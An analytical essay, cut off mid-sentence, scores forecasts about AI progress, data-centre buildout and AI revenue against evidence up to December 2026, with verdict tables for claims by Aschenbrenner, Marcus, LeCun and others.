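In late 2024, the evidence seemed to favor those who doubted that AI would keep advancing quickly. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor's *Is AI progress slowing down?* described three news reports in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into trouble with their next models. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it had trained with roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did worse in mathematics than o3-mini, a small and much cheaper model.

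Models like o3-mini get better answers by reasoning at run time, which means using more computation on each question after training is over. The developer starts with an ordinary language model and gives it many problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for attempts that end in correct answers. Over many rounds, the model learns to write out long chains of intermediate steps, notice mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%.

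Situational Awareness described this opportunity three months before o1 appeared. Aschenbrenner suggested that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct themselves, letting them reason for millions of tokens instead of hundreds. He also cited a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace one OOM of training. If language models followed a similar rule, he reasoned, four more OOMs at run time might match three OOMs of training, or roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Nobody has shown that the Hex ratio applies to language models, but he was right that the next gains would come from training models to reason for longer.

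Narayanan and Kapoor were also partly right. They had denied only that scaling *alone* would lead to AGI, and the industry did have to add a new training method. They also discussed self-play, in which a system improves by learning from its own attempts, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did in the board game Go. They thought it might work for writing code but expected such areas "to be the exception rather than the rule". Reasoning models don't strictly learn by self-play, but the pattern has been much the same, with the largest gains in code and mathematics, where a program can check the result. However, developers can scale the new method too, by using more computation for both the reinforcement learning and the reasoning. Anyone who took "we may already be done" to mean that extra computation would soon bring little improvement was wrong.

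Marcus made the most precise sceptical forecasts. He predicted no massive advance in 2024, adding in brackets that there would be no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged all seven of his predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a "possible asterisk" for o3. GPT-5 didn't arrive until August 2025, later than many people had expected. But o1 and o3 were a large advance by any ordinary meaning of the words, at least in mathematics and science, so the possible exception he noted for o3 is most of what is in dispute. The timing of o3 also matters a little, because OpenAI only announced it in December 2024 and released it the following April.

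For 2025 Marcus sorted 25 predictions by confidence, and he later counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. Many of these were safe predictions, such as that hallucinations (confident false answers) would continue and that copyright lawsuits would last all year. His forecast that there would be no AGI in 2025 was a real test, since Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of that year. Another real test was his claim that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks ranged from following the plot of a new film to writing long programs without bugs. No system solved more than four by Marcus's own count, which deserves some caution. He also expected agents to be unreliable "except possibly in very narrow use cases", but programming turned out to be a very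 large exception.

In 2024 LeCun said that language models "can't really reason" and could plan only things they had been trained on. The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs* quotes him denying that they could reason "in any reasonable definition of the term". By February 2026, in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he was calling them strong "in domains where language supports reasoning", including code, mathematics and law. That is a substantial concession, but he still considered them a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the physical world.

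His best-known argument compares text with what a child sees. In the TIME interview he put a model's training text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and the visual data that reaches a child's brain by the age of four at about 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times more. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November, has him making the same argument with different numbers:

child's visual data ≈ 2 megabytes per second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

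He now put the text at about 10¹⁴ bytes as well. The 50-fold gap had disappeared, mostly because he had cut his estimate for the optic nerve by a factor of ten. He still drew the same conclusion, so it can't rest on the comparison. His claim that training on text alone will never reach human level may still be true, but leading models also learn from images and from the results of their own actions, so the claim applies less to them than it appears to.

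### How long a task can an agent finish?

Both of Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2027 concern long projects, but benchmark questions are short. The best-known measure of the length of tasks that models can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. The horizon uses human time as a measure of a task's difficulty and doesn't measure how long the model itself runs.

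GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, while that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Using the January 2026 version of its method, METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on its older set of tasks. Most of that difference came from re-estimating old models. With the new tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The values for individual models are clearly rough, but there is no doubt that horizons have grown.

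Time-horizon estimates are even rougher at the top of the range. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in spring 2026, and warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR can locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails enough tasks, and METR's set had too few long ones.

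Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive and the later part more so.

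The choice of 50% matters even more for the remote-worker forecast. METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was only about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6. An employer would not keep someone who failed one in five hour-long tasks. If a working day consisted of eight such tasks and failures were independent, the model would complete all eight on about one day in six.

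The 50% and 80% horizons lead to different conclusions about 2027. If a "project" means a working month, or 160 hours, and both horizons keep doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon would reach a month around May 2027, but the 80% horizon would take until the middle of 2028. Whether Aschenbrenner's forecast came true would then depend on how reliable he meant a colleague to be, which he didn't say. The calculation also extends the trend well past the task lengths that METR could measure reliably.

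### A colleague who works for weeks

Aschenbrenner expected an AI remote worker by 2027. He imagined it learning how a company operates and then "going away for weeks to independently complete the project", which would require more than the ability to solve long tasks.

Products for general office work started poorly. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He argues that nothing released in 2025 did for other occupations what coding agents had done for programmers.

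The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests this more systematically. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agent's work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Every leading model of late 2026 came out after that, so the figure is a starting point and only weak evidence of present ability. But models of the same period were already beating experts at GPQA, which shows that results on the two kinds of test can differ widely.

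In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses more recent data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that agents complete much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents at OpenAI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would suggest, so the gap was widening. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks being weighted toward tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed.

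This is probably the best evidence against the remote-worker forecast, but it may partly reflect staff habits rather than what agents can do. Staff choose which tasks to give an agent, and people who are used to handing over an hour's work may keep doing so after the agent can manage a day's. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which had not released figures in the same detail.

### AI that does AI research

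Aschenbrenner's lower standard for AGI covers both AI research and engineering, and models are much further along in engineering than in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but the judges were unusually well placed to assess the answers because they had worked on the same questions.

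METR found a similar weakness on a larger set of tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested publicly available models on work relevant to speeding up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by poor results on open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to them because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

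The companies' own figures suggest faster change. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify it. The 26% figure measures who directs the tasks, not how fast research is going. Anthropic estimated the speed-up in research at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, both short of a doubling.

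METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and on 5 November published its own estimate of how much AI progress had sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's index of benchmarks, METR found models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than Anthropic's figure of 1.7 because METR included models that the company had not yet released. METR's broader estimate was 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with much less certainty.

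The "almost double" figure is best treated as provisional. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate overall improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. METR gave little weight to polls in which staff claimed to work up to 12 times faster.

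Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, less than a year away. But METR reports that researchers at Anthropic mostly use the models as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions play a small part, although it saw signs that they would soon play a larger one. A doubling is also far below the speed-up of tenfold or more that Aschenbrenner expected from automated researchers.

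### Verdicts on 4 December 2026

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: models outpace college graduates by 2025/26 | Right for problem-solving; not yet due for graduate work in general | The period ends on 31 December, and the evidence from real work is against the broader reading |
| Aschenbrenner: AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025–2026 | Right | GPQA, then FrontierMath Tier 4 |
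| Aschenbrenner: an agent works like a remote colleague by 2027 | Not yet due | Long tasks are coming within reach, but reliability is well behind |
| Aschenbrenner: models can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Not yet due | Engineering is close; choosing and judging research is not |
| Amodei: "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | Cannot be scored | He also said it might take much longer |
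| Narayanan and Kapoor: scaling "may already be done" | Cannot be scored | They allowed for either outcome |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: scaling alone will not produce AGI | Cannot be scored | Nothing has refuted it, and developers no longer rely on scaling alone |
| Marcus: no massive advance in 2024 | Right by his own yardstick; wrong on the plain wording | GPT-5 did not appear, but o1 and o3 did |
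| Marcus: no AGI in 2025, and no more than four of the bet's tasks solved | Right | The second part rests on his own count |
| LeCun: language models can't reason, or plan beyond their training | Wrong, if he meant a lasting limit | FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3; he has since conceded part of it |
| LeCun: language models are not a path to human-level intelligence | Cannot be scored | He set no date or test |

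## Was the computing capacity built?

Aschenbrenner's construction forecasts are his easiest claims to check because they concern measurable quantities: chips, megawatts and dollars. By late 2026 the largest AI data centres were about as big as he had expected, and companies were spending somewhat more than he had expected. His figures for 2028 look much harder to reach.

He published two tables in Situational Awareness. One tracks the largest training cluster, which he expected to grow by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from GPT-4's cluster. The other covers the whole world's investment in AI, which he expected to roughly double each year. Their main columns, which he called rough back-of-the-envelope figures, were:

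| Year | Largest cluster, in H100-equivalents | Its power | Its cost | World AI investment that year | World AI power, compared with US electricity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Billions | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Tens of billions | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | Over $1 trillion | $8 trillion | 100% |

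### The largest cluster

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the data centre has the computing capacity of 1.11 million H100s, needs 946 MW for its computing hardware and cost $35.8 billion. Workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the site reached its present size by June 2026, 16 months later.

These figures are estimates based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company filings. Epoch's power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The 946 MW for Colossus 2 excludes cooling, which Aschenbrenner's gigawatt included. With Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other losses, the site would need about 1.3 GW. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana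 had overtaken Colossus 2 in power, with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity, and the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had 7% as much.

The pace of growth also fits the forecast of half an order of magnitude a year, which means doubling every 7.2 months. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

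Aschenbrenner was forecasting training clusters, so the main objection is that a large data centre can do many things at once. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and nobody has announced a training run that used the whole site. Sharing makes little difference to the verdict, however, because Epoch projected that New Carlisle, which serves only Anthropic, would reach 820,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, and that Meta's Prometheus site would reach 840,000 in August. Both figures are less than 20% below the million H100-equivalents that Aschenbrenner forecast.

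He expected ten times as much for 2028. The largest site in Epoch AI's projections for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, and no site on Epoch's list is planned to have more than about 2.3 GW of computing hardware. But Epoch includes only projects already under construction, and a company can build a very large site in less than two years, as happened with Colossus 2. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on the Colossus sites in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Projects also fall behind schedule. When Epoch launched its data-centre database, it expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a quarter more than the site has.

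### How much of the spending is for AI?

In January 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend at least $640 billion on capital projects that year. By July their plans had risen to $720–745 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In October Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. These changes brought the combined plans to $720–740 billion. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including $210 billion in the third quarter. Spending the same amount in the fourth quarter would bring the year's total to about $725 billion.

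That total isn't comparable with Aschenbrenner's $500 billion, because it includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* put the AI share at about 75% for the five largest spenders. If that share holds for these four, they will invest about $540–555 billion in AI. The firms also define capital spending differently. *Hyperscaler Capex Guidance Passes $700B for 2026* (2026) notes that Amazon quotes cash spending, while Microsoft and Meta include some leases. Still, even at a 70% AI share, the four would pass $500 billion, excluding SpaceX's planned $88 billion, other cloud companies and China.

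Two much larger figures have also been published, but neither measures what Aschenbrenner forecast. Gartner (2026) forecast $2.59 trillion of AI spending in 2026, but less than half of that was infrastructure, a category that includes both AI chips and the cloud services that run on them. The total can count the same chip more than once, when a cloud company buys it and again when customers rent it. Dell'Oro, a market research firm, expected capital spending on data centres of every kind to exceed $1 trillion, according to Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*.

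Some of the increase in planned spending since January probably reflects higher prices rather than more computing capacity. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) found that shortages, particularly of memory chips, were forcing companies to raise their spending plans.

Aschenbrenner also expected AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. Bank of America's analysts think the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If the same 75% share went to AI, that would be up to about $870 billion, and other companies would have to spend at least another $130 billion or so for the forecast to hold.

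### What 5% of American electricity meant

Aschenbrenner's 5% is the power drawn by all the AI chips in the world as a share of US electricity production, which he used only as a yardstick. He notes in a footnote that not all of the chips would be in the United States.

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, a year before the forecast's date, would need about 30 GW to run at full power, including cooling and other equipment. That equals about 6% of US electricity generation, which averages 485 GW (about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year).

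Actual consumption was lower, because chips spend much of their time idle or partly used. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory modelled consumption server by server in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026). For 2030 they assume that AI servers answering users' requests will run at only 20% of their maximum. They estimate that American data centres of every kind used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, puts AI's share of data-centre use at 15–25%, according to ENGIE Resources' *Data Center Forecasts Continue to Rise* (2026). AI therefore used roughly 1% of US electricity. Without the footnote, Aschenbrenner's figure would seem wrong by a factor of about five.

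His later figures are much further from what energy analysts expect. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects data centres to use about 12% of US electricity in 2030, with nearly half of the projected capacity serving AI. BloombergNEF also expects the United States to have about 64% of the world's AI chips, measured by power demand, by 2033. Together those figures imply that AI worldwide would use the equivalent of about 9% of US electricity output in 2030. Aschenbrenner expected 20% in 2028 and 100% in 2030. But energy forecasters have kept raising their forecasts. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9–17% of US electricity in 2030, with demand 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios.

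### How much computing went into one model?

Companies use the chips in large data centres for experiments and for answering users as well as for training, so the size of these centres doesn't prove that companies are training proportionally larger models. Organisations other than the best-known laboratories also have much of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together had fewer than 4 million.

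Aschenbrenner's rule for training can be checked separately. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Growth of half an OOM a year then gives:

training operations = 2.1 × 10²⁵ × 10^(0.5 × years since March 2023)

For July 2025 the result is about 3 × 10²⁶. Epoch estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released that month, well above the line. Aschenbrenner started his own line in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, which raises every later point by a factor of about two and puts Grok 4 slightly below his line. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was between 0.47 and 0.59 OOMs a year, depending on the starting date, so half an OOM a year was a good estimate.

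OpenAI didn't keep to this pace. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, which still matched the line that starts in March 2023. But GPT-5, released six months later, probably used less than GPT-4.5. In September 2025, researchers at Epoch attributed this to the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI had found that, for the same amount of compute, reinforcement learning on a smaller model improved performance more than making the original model larger. Doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments, training problems and time, while competitors were releasing new models every few months.

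A smaller model was also cheaper to run. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million tokens of GPT-4.5's output but only $10 for GPT-5's. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, that difference matters more than the cost of a single training run. The same researchers expected the decline to be temporary, because OpenAI would eventually use up the easy gains from reinforcement learning and have much more hardware.

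For December 2026, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. Nobody has published an estimate for any closed frontier model from late 2026, so the formula can't be checked after Grok 4. Colossus 2 had enough hardware to reach the formula's total in about six weeks if all of it trained one model with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its maximum speed, a fairly ordinary rate for large runs. It is not publicly known whether SpaceXAI or anyone else did this.

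### Which shortages appeared?

Two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, in August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, the most detailed attempt to find out what might stop training runs from growing. They calculated how large a run each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (operations) | Reason for the limit |
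|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Electricity available to a network of US data centres |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Production of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Text, images, video and synthetic data |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Time that chips need to exchange results, which extra chips can't shorten |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips would be the first constraints. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than ten times what Aschenbrenner's rule gives for December 2026, so the study did not imply a hard limit by then.

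Most of the shortages that appeared were in the two areas the study ranked first. Memory chips became scarce, as both Epoch and Aschenbrenner had warned. Aschenbrenner had thought chips would probably be a smaller problem than power overall, but he expected memory and packaging to limit production in the near term. Electricity was difficult because companies couldn't get generators or grid connections quickly enough. By January 2026, developers of the largest proposed campuses intended to build their own off-grid power supplies, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

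Local opposition, which wasn't one of Epoch's four constraints, has also held up projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks protests against data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that sum was for delays, and companies can often move a project to another county, so opposition has affected where they build more clearly than how much. None of these shortages kept the largest sites from growing at the pace Aschenbrenner expected, but they raised costs and may matter more as sites approach 10 GW.

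### Natural gas and the Gulf

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could solve its power problem with natural gas. He calculated that the Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to generate almost 150 GW, and that about 1,200 new wells could supply a 100 GW cluster. Forty rigs could drill those wells in less than a year. He thought the generators would be harder and would cost about $100 billion, but he expected that developers could build efficient gas plants in about two years. He considered the barriers "entirely self-made", chiefly climate commitments and slow permits.

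Technology companies did turn to gas despite their climate pledges. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists ten gas plants for Meta's Hyperion and a 5 GW project in West Texas involving Microsoft and Chevron. It also lists more than 250 GW of planned gas capacity across the country. xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just over the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch suggests it may have done so to get faster approval.

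Aschenbrenner was right about the fuel and right that generators would be the harder part, but he underestimated the wait for them. The same article reports that delivery times for the largest turbines reached six years and that manufacturers had sold their production through 2027. Looser climate rules can't fix this shortage, because factories can't make turbines fast enough.

He also warned that if America didn't build fast enough, companies would put their data centres in the Middle East. A government there might steal a model's trained parameters, which is easier with physical access to the machines, or seize the site once the race to AGI intensified. He mentioned a rumour that someone was building a cluster of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in Kuwait.

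No Kuwaiti site appears in Epoch's data, and the first site with a million H100-equivalents was in Tennessee. But the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI to use. Epoch projected that it would have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity, and 2 million by January 2028, which would make it one of the largest in the world. In November 2025 the US government helped by approving the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN. Companies are building in the Gulf, as Aschenbrenner feared, but in addition to American sites rather than in place of them. No theft or seizure has become public, and he expected the danger of seizure to come later in the race, so the projects built so far can't show whether he was right about the risk.

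### Does the buildout refute the sceptics?

None of the sceptics in this comparison forecast that spending would stop by a particular date. Covello's warning that investors might lose enthusiasm within 18 months was conditional, and Cahn asked about revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that models would keep getting larger, but they did not doubt that training computation would grow for a while.

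Financial analysts were the forecasters who were clearly wrong. In June 2024, by Aschenbrenner's account, most of them expected Nvidia's revenue to be $120–130 billion in 2025, while he thought it would obviously exceed $200 billion. Nvidia reported about $216 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) noted that analysts had also consistently underestimated AI capital spending, and they continued to do so. CreditSights, for example, expected five companies to spend $602 billion in 2026, and four of them now plan to spend at least $720 billion. Aschenbrenner deserves credit for making a correct numerical forecast that informed people disagreed with.

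The buildout is weaker evidence against Covello and Cahn. Companies build data centres because their managers expect AI to be profitable, but the spending doesn't show whether they are right. To show that an enormous buildout was possible, Aschenbrenner pointed out that British railway investment in the 1840s came to about 40% of a year's GDP, and that telecoms companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money on internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001. Investors lost heavily in both cases, even though the railways and fibre-optic cables proved useful for decades. Cahn expected something similar for AI.

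The way companies pay for the buildout also makes it depend more on investors' confidence. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45 billion more than their businesses brought in, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua. A year earlier they had $36 billion left over. LaC News24 reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. When they published their results in October, their combined market value fell by almost $900 billion.

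So far this hasn't reduced construction. Covello's 18 months ended in December 2025, yet the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald considers a combined $1 trillion likely in 2027. The buildout refutes any prediction that investors would refuse to pay for it by 2026, but whether they will earn their money back depends on revenue.

### Verdicts on the buildout

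| Claim | Verdict on 4 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: the largest cluster has about 1 million H100-equivalents and draws 1 GW in about 2026 | Right | Colossus 2 passed a million; the largest sites with one user were within a quarter of it |
| Aschenbrenner: world AI investment reaches about $500 billion in 2026 | Right | Four companies probably exceed it by themselves |
| Aschenbrenner: AI investment passes $1 trillion a year by 2027 | Not yet due | Current plans make it possible |
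| Aschenbrenner: AI's power equals 5% of US electricity output in 2026 | Right for the chips' maximum power | Actual use was lower, and AI's share of US consumption was about 1% |
| Aschenbrenner: training computation grows by half an OOM a year | Right to July 2025; cannot be scored since | Grok 4 fits, but companies don't publish later figures |
| Aschenbrenner: the largest cluster has 10 million H100-equivalents and draws 10 GW in about 2028 | Not yet due | Projects under construction are far smaller |
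| Aschenbrenner: natural gas can power the clusters quickly | Partly right | Companies chose gas, but turbines take years to arrive |
| Aschenbrenner: data centres in the Gulf are a security risk | Cannot be scored | Companies are building there, but no theft or seizure is known |
| Sevilla and colleagues: a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is feasible by 2030 | Not yet due | The shortages so far are mostly in power and chips, as they expected |
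| Covello: investors may lose enthusiasm by late 2025 if important uses don't appear | Cannot be scored | Spending kept rising, but he said only "might" and attached a condition |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: developers may stop making models larger | Cannot be scored | GPT-5 fits the claim, but companies keep later models' sizes secret |

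## Did AI revenue grow fast enough?

AI sales grew about as fast as Aschenbrenner's trend implied. He had expected a company like Google or Microsoft to lead the growth, but the start-up Anthropic did. Sales still covered only a small part of the spending that Cahn and Covello had questioned.

### The wording and the arithmetic

Aschenbrenner gave the forecast twice in one chapter of Situational Awareness. In the opening summary he thought it plausible that "companies like Google or Microsoft" would reach a $100 billion revenue run rate from AI by "~2026". Later he extrapolated "very naively" that "a big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" would reach that rate in mid-2026 from AI products and from selling developers access to its models.

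His trend extends OpenAI's six-month doubling from February 2024:

run rate = $2 billion × 2^(months since February 2024 ÷ 6)

The formula gives about $50 billion for mid-2026 and doesn't reach $100 billion until December, so a company that followed his trend exactly would reach only half of his target by mid-2026. Reaching $100 billion by then required fifty-fold growth in 28 months, or a doubling about every five months.

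| Date | Aschenbrenner's trend | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $25 billion | $21 billion | About $9 billion |
| End of February 2026 | $32 billion | $25 billion | No figure |
| Mid-2026 | About $50 billion | About $29 billion (inferred) | About $55 billion (interpolated) |
| September 2026 | About $70 billion | About $50 billion | $68 billion (third-quarter average) |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Anthropic's quarterly revenue comes from its filings with US regulators before it went public in November. In May the company itself announced a run rate above $47 billion, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. Reuters got the next figure, more than $65 billion at the end of July, from an unnamed source. It is credible because Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives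 third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. The mid-2026 figure of about $55 billion is an interpolation between the May and July figures.

OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures reach the public through leaks. The two earliest figures in the table come from The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*, which summarised a report by the technology news site The Information. In August, unnamed people told Bloomberg that the run rate had passed $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios' unnamed sources put it at almost $70 billion, up 70% since the start of the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026).

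The $70 billion figure was wrong. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors had taken the $40 billion run rate from August and applied the 70% growth that OpenAI reported to them. But that growth was measured from the start of July, so the August figure already included part of it. The correct run rate for September was about $50 billion, which implies about $29 billion at the start of July. On these figures, OpenAI's run rate had doubled every six and a half months or slightly longer, on average, since February 2024.

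### One big company, any company or the whole industry

As Aschenbrenner worded the forecast, a big technology company has to reach the target. Microsoft and Google both have cloud businesses of about the right size, but these also sell ordinary storage, databases and computing. Google Cloud took in $24.8 billion in the quarter to June, according to *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud* (Moyo, 2026). That is a rate of $99 billion a year, so Google Cloud would have fallen just short of the target even if everything it sold had been AI. The $100 billion in Moyo's headline also covers all of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

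Microsoft's AI sales have to be estimated. Chief executive Satya Nadella said in January 2025 that they were running at $13 billion a year, up 175% from a year earlier. At that growth rate, they would have reached about $25 billion by September 2025. Over the following year, Azure's quarterly revenue rose 48% to $33.17 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). That is an annualized increase of about $43 billion. If AI still accounted for about half of Azure's growth, as it had in early 2025, and Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, brought in another $11 billion, AI sales were running at about $57 billion a year by September 2026. At midyear they would have been lower, roughly half of Aschenbrenner's target. In October Nadella announced that revenue from Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications, had more than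 tripled, but the highlights in Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* include no new total for AI.

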